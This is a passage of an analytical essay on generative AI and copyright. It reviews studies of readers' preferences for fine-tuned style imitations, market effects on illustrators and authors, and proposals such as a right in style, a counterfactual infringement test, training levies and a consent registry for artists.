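### What readers preferred

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on literary imitation. Writers from master's programmes in creative writing imitated 50 award-winning authors with varied styles in passages of up to 450 words, as did ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Then 28 readers with similar training in writing and 131 members of the public compared the passages in pairs, without knowing which came from a model, and judged which was better written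 and which was closer to the author's style.

At first the models worked from prompts containing instructions and examples, and the experts strongly preferred the human writers. The odds ratios were 0.16 for style and 0.13 for quality, where 1 means no preference and lower numbers favour the humans. The other readers had mixed opinions.

The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of individual authors, and the experts' preferences reversed. They now strongly preferred the model's passages for imitation of style (odds ratio 8.16) and somewhat preferred them for writing quality (odds ratio 1.87). The public's preferences moved in the same direction. Fine-tuning had removed many of the clichés that made the earlier passages sound like AI. A leading AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

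Fine-tuning a model and generating text cost a median of $81 per author, about 99.7% less than the study's estimate of a professional writer's fee. The $81 does not include the cost of turning the raw output into a publishable book.

This is good evidence that a model can produce short imitations that people like, and that fine-tuning it on one author makes a large difference. It is weaker evidence about sales, because nobody had to read a whole novel or pay for anything. The human writers were also imitating the authors, so the experiment did not show that readers preferred the model to the authors themselves. Nor did it isolate the effect of including an author's books in ordinary training, because ChatGPT had probably already been trained on some of them before the researchers fine-tuned it.

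### Sales and commissions

Other researchers have studied actual markets. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) found that job advertisements for image creation on a large freelancing platform fell by 17%, relative to work that was harder to automate, after image generators became available. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) examined an online marketplace for images that began to accept AI pictures. The number of pictures grew quickly and AI pictures crowded out some made without AI, though buyers gained from the wider choice. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) found that the number of new books on Amazon roughly tripled after language models became widely available, while the average new book became less appealing to readers.

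These studies support Chhabria's prediction that AI would greatly increase the supply of competing works. They do not measure how much a particular author loses when people imitate her, or how much of that loss comes from training on her books. For example, a client might stop hiring illustrators because a model can make decent pictures, even if the model was trained only on licensed photographs.

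Lost commissions also fit awkwardly into the fair use test, under which courts consider the market for the work the developer copied. If a magazine generates a picture of a football match instead of hiring the illustrator, she loses a job, but her picture of the flooded street may sell as well as before. She could try to show that clients would otherwise have licensed her existing pictures. For many illustrators, though, future work is worth more than past work, and the dilution argument does little to protect it.

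### The argument for a right in style

The market dilution argument would help artists only when a developer had copied their work and needed a defence. Some artists want a right to object to the imitation itself. They argue first that an imitation can replace the author's own work. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon's results make that plausible for short pieces of prose, and a magazine that wants a picture in an illustrator's style may not care who made it.

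The usual objection is that artists share their styles. Suppose ten illustrators use thin red outlines and a model learns the technique from all of them. If a client generates a picture with red outlines, it's hard to say which of the ten lost the job, or whether any of them did. The objection is weaker if the client typed one illustrator's name, and weaker still if someone had fine-tuned the model on her pictures alone, because the client then clearly wanted her style and not just a fashionable technique.

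Supporters also argue that leaving style unprotected made sense only while imitation was slow. A painter had to practise for months or years to imitate another convincingly, and could then finish only so many pictures, which limited the harm without a law. A model removes that limit, and the $81 cost is less than most illustrators charge for a single drawing.

Critics answer that a right in style would also bind human artists. Writing about dilution, Authors Alliance told Stein that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it." That warning applies even more to a right in style. Legislatures can limit a law to machines, however, as the NO FAKES bill does by covering computer-generated voices but not human impressionists. Mixed cases would be difficult, such as an illustrator who generates a rough sketch in another artist's style and then paints over it by hand.

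The last part of the argument, that existing law gives imitated artists no remedy, is only partly true. But an artist probably has no claim if a developer trained lawfully and sells an imitation that takes only her style and doesn't mislead buyers. To give her one, lawmakers would have to define the limits of her style.

Software can help with this to some extent. Jia, Huang and colleagues (*From Imitation to Innovation*, 2025) built a system that groups pictures by style, using both the images and written descriptions. Their reference collection has 364,297 works by 2,785 artists. They treated a group as showing one artist's distinct style if more than half of its works were by that artist.

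That rule is reasonable for organising a database but would be a poor basis for a property right. Almost half the pictures in "her" group might be by other people, some of whom may have painted that way first. Jia and colleagues also had to choose numerical thresholds for how alike two pictures must be, and a small change in a threshold could make a lawful picture unlawful. They devised their own legal criteria, including a consistent style across many works, which copyright law doesn't require.

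The argument therefore supports regulating specific uses of AI more than letting artists own their styles. Several proposals attempt such regulation, and two examples help compare them. In the first, a student spends a year studying the 200 pictures on the illustrator's website, then sells her own football scenes with thin red outlines. In the second, a company trains a model on pictures by a million artists, including the illustrator. Under a full right in style, both the student and the company could be liable for selling pictures of the same football match.

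### Outputs that needed the work

*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026) proposes that an output would infringe on an existing work if the model could not have produced the output without training on that work. This test does not depend on how similar the two works are. Liang and Lu intend it to supplement present copyright law, not replace it.

To state the test formally, let C be the collection of works a model trained on, and g(C) everything the model could then produce. An output x infringes on a work c if

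x ∈ g(C) but x ∉ g(C \ {c}),

where C \ {c} is the collection without c. An output is permissible if the model could still have made it after losing any single work.

Suppose pictures differ only in the thickness of their outlines, on a scale from 0 to 10, and a model can produce any thickness between those of two pictures it has trained on. Four pictures have thicknesses of 0, 1, 9 and 10. Without the picture at 10, the model could not go above 9, so any output between 9 and 10 infringes on that picture. Outputs between 0 and 1 infringe on the picture at 0 for the same reason. Outputs from 1 to 9, which make up 80% of the model's range, are permissible.

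Liang and Lu then consider what happens as artists add new works. The result depends on how often someone makes something far outside the existing range. If such works are extremely rare (a light-tailed distribution), the gaps at the edges become small compared with the whole range. Under some further technical conditions, the permissible share then approaches 100%, because the model nearly always has another way to reach the same output. The test would therefore rarely restrict a developer with enough data.

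In a heavy-tailed distribution, breakthroughs keep occurring, and each may be so different from everything else that the model can't produce anything close to it without training on it. Liang and Lu give the example of the Pareto distribution, in which a few extreme values are much larger than the rest. If outline thickness had no upper limit and followed a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2, the largest value would usually be well above the second largest. The permissible share would average about two-thirds, however many pictures the model trained on.

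Liang and Lu suggest that avant-garde art and literary fiction may be heavy-tailed, while genre fiction and commercial films may be light-tailed. If so, their test would give the least protection to the writers Chhabria thought most at risk from dilution, because a typical romance novel is easy to replace both for readers and in a training set.

Applying the test to real models would be difficult. A language model usually gives every possible sequence of words some probability, however tiny, so almost no output would be impossible without a particular book. A court would need to set a minimum probability, and the result could depend on the minimum it chose. Retraining a large model without each disputed work would normally cost too much. Liang and Lu suggest estimating the effect of removing a work, or checking whether models that never trained on it produce similar outputs.

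The test also needs adjusting before it could protect a style. As with near access-freeness, removing a single picture would barely change how well the model could imitate the illustrator. Liang and Lu offer an extension that removes a whole group of works at once, which might give her a claim over her catalogue. But if all million artists counted as one group, the test would remove all their works, and nearly everything modern that the model produced could infringe.

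Liang and Lu note that their definition could apply equally to human creators. Under the test, if the student learned this way of drawing only from the illustrator, her football scenes would infringe because she could not have painted them without the illustrator's catalogue. The company's model might produce the same scenes lawfully, because several of the million artists it was trained on may draw much like the illustrator. The test would therefore have to exclude human artists to avoid penalising those who learned a style from one person.

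The student's pictures could also weaken the illustrator's claim against the company. If the company lawfully added them to its training data, the model could learn the style without the illustrator's pictures. A developer could pay someone to imitate her for this purpose.

### Levies and payments for training

A payment scheme does not require anyone to prove that an output depended on a particular work. Many European countries already charge a levy on devices and blank discs that people use for private copying, and collecting societies share the money among copyright owners. *The forgotten creator* (Geiger and Iaia, 2024) proposes a similar right to payment when companies use works to train generative models. *Generative AI and Author Remuneration* (Senftleben, 2023) instead proposes charging for AI output that can replace human work and using the money to support human authors.

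These proposals respond to different harms. A payment for training compensates people whose works the developer copied. A levy on output also responds to artists' loss of work, and a developer would owe it even if it had trained only on paintings that are out of copyright. That makes the levy closer to a tax on competition from machines. It may be a fair way to support artists, but it has little to do with what the developer took from each of them.

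Under either scheme, the company would have to pay and the student would not, but each artist might receive little. A fund of $100 million a year, divided equally among the million artists, would pay each of them $100 a year before administrative costs. Dividing it in proportion to sales would mostly reward already successful artists. Dividing it in proportion to how often users typed each artist's name would better compensate the most imitated artists, but it would pay nothing when users described a style without naming anyone.

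Payment schemes do address a practical problem with ordinary licences. Chhabria's opinion records that Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million to license books. Meta then found that publishers generally did not own the rights to license books for AI training. Individual authors owned them, and no organisation could license them collectively. Sag thinks ordinary licensing can handle millions of rights but not the billions needed to train the most advanced models. Under a statutory levy, a company would not have to find every owner before training.

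The Justice Department warns that licence fees could leave AI training to the largest technology companies and mainly benefit old media companies with large archives. A small developer could manage a levy set as a share of revenue much more easily than a large payment in advance. The concern about archives is harder to address, since a newspaper with millions of articles would expect a larger payment than a freelance writer with forty. Chhabria dismissed the fear that having to pay would stop the technology. Meta itself estimated that generative AI would bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years.

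In March 2026 the White House encouraged Congress to consider making collective licensing possible, but suggested that any such law should not decide when developers need a licence. Such a law would help companies that want to pay but do little about those that don't. The Mass Law Blog suggests that collective or compulsory licensing by statute might handle dilution better than case-by-case fair use rulings. This seems right, because a judge in a fair use case mostly decides who wins, while a legislature can set a rate and decide how to divide the money.

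UNSW's *Copyright Plus proposes a fairer deal for creators* (2026) describes Copyright Plus, a framework that aims to help Australian creators "without turning back the clock on AI." That aim suggests that AI companies would keep using their models, and that the framework would put paying creators ahead of stopping the technology. A scheme directed at AI companies would leave the student free to paint. To pay the illustrator for a model trained in California on the work of a million artists, the scheme would need to cover AI services sold in Australia as well as copies made there, and her share could still be small.

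The main drawback of any compulsory payment scheme is that artists cannot refuse to have their style imitated. An artist who would never let a weapons company use her style might receive $100 a year and have to accept the company's advertisements in that style. Others may not want imitations of their work at any price.

### Consent for particular uses

Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) propose in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* that artists decide which uses to allow. They work at Sony AI, part of the group whose music company is suing Suno and Udio. They object that permission to train is all or nothing. An artist who gives it has little control over what people later make with the model, and one who refuses may miss uses she would have welcomed.

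The proposed system would check for consent on each user request. One program would read the prompt and pick out any artist, song or other specific work it mentioned. Another would look these up in a registry where rights holders record their conditions. An artist could, for example, allow imitations for private use but not in advertisements, or permit one album and exclude another. She could change her mind later or let her consent expire. If she had not registered, the system would treat her as not having consented.

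Hutiri and colleagues illustrate this with a request to sing Adele's "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the musician Grimes. The system would refuse because Grimes allows people to use her voice only with their own original material, and because the system would find no permission for "Rolling in the Deep". The user could then write a new song and try again.

The registry could cover an artist's style even though copyright does not. If the illustrator agreed to children's books but not to advertising, the company could follow those instructions just by recognising her name, because people already use artists' names to ask for imitations. No court would have to define her style, which is an advantage over a property right.

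But users could describe an artist's style instead of naming the artist, just as a prompt can produce Mario without naming him. Hutiri and colleagues accept that their system cannot obtain consent for general categories such as a genre or an artistic period. A detailed description falls between a general category and a request for one artist. They also expect some people to try to trick the system, and warn that well-known artists may earn most of the money because users ask for them by name.

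The student would be unaffected, since she paints without typing prompts. The million-artist model would still draw on everyone's pictures whenever a user asked for "a football match" without naming an artist, and the registry would pay nobody for that. Companies would also need a reason to join, since one that refused requests for the illustrator's style might lose customers to a competitor that accepted them.
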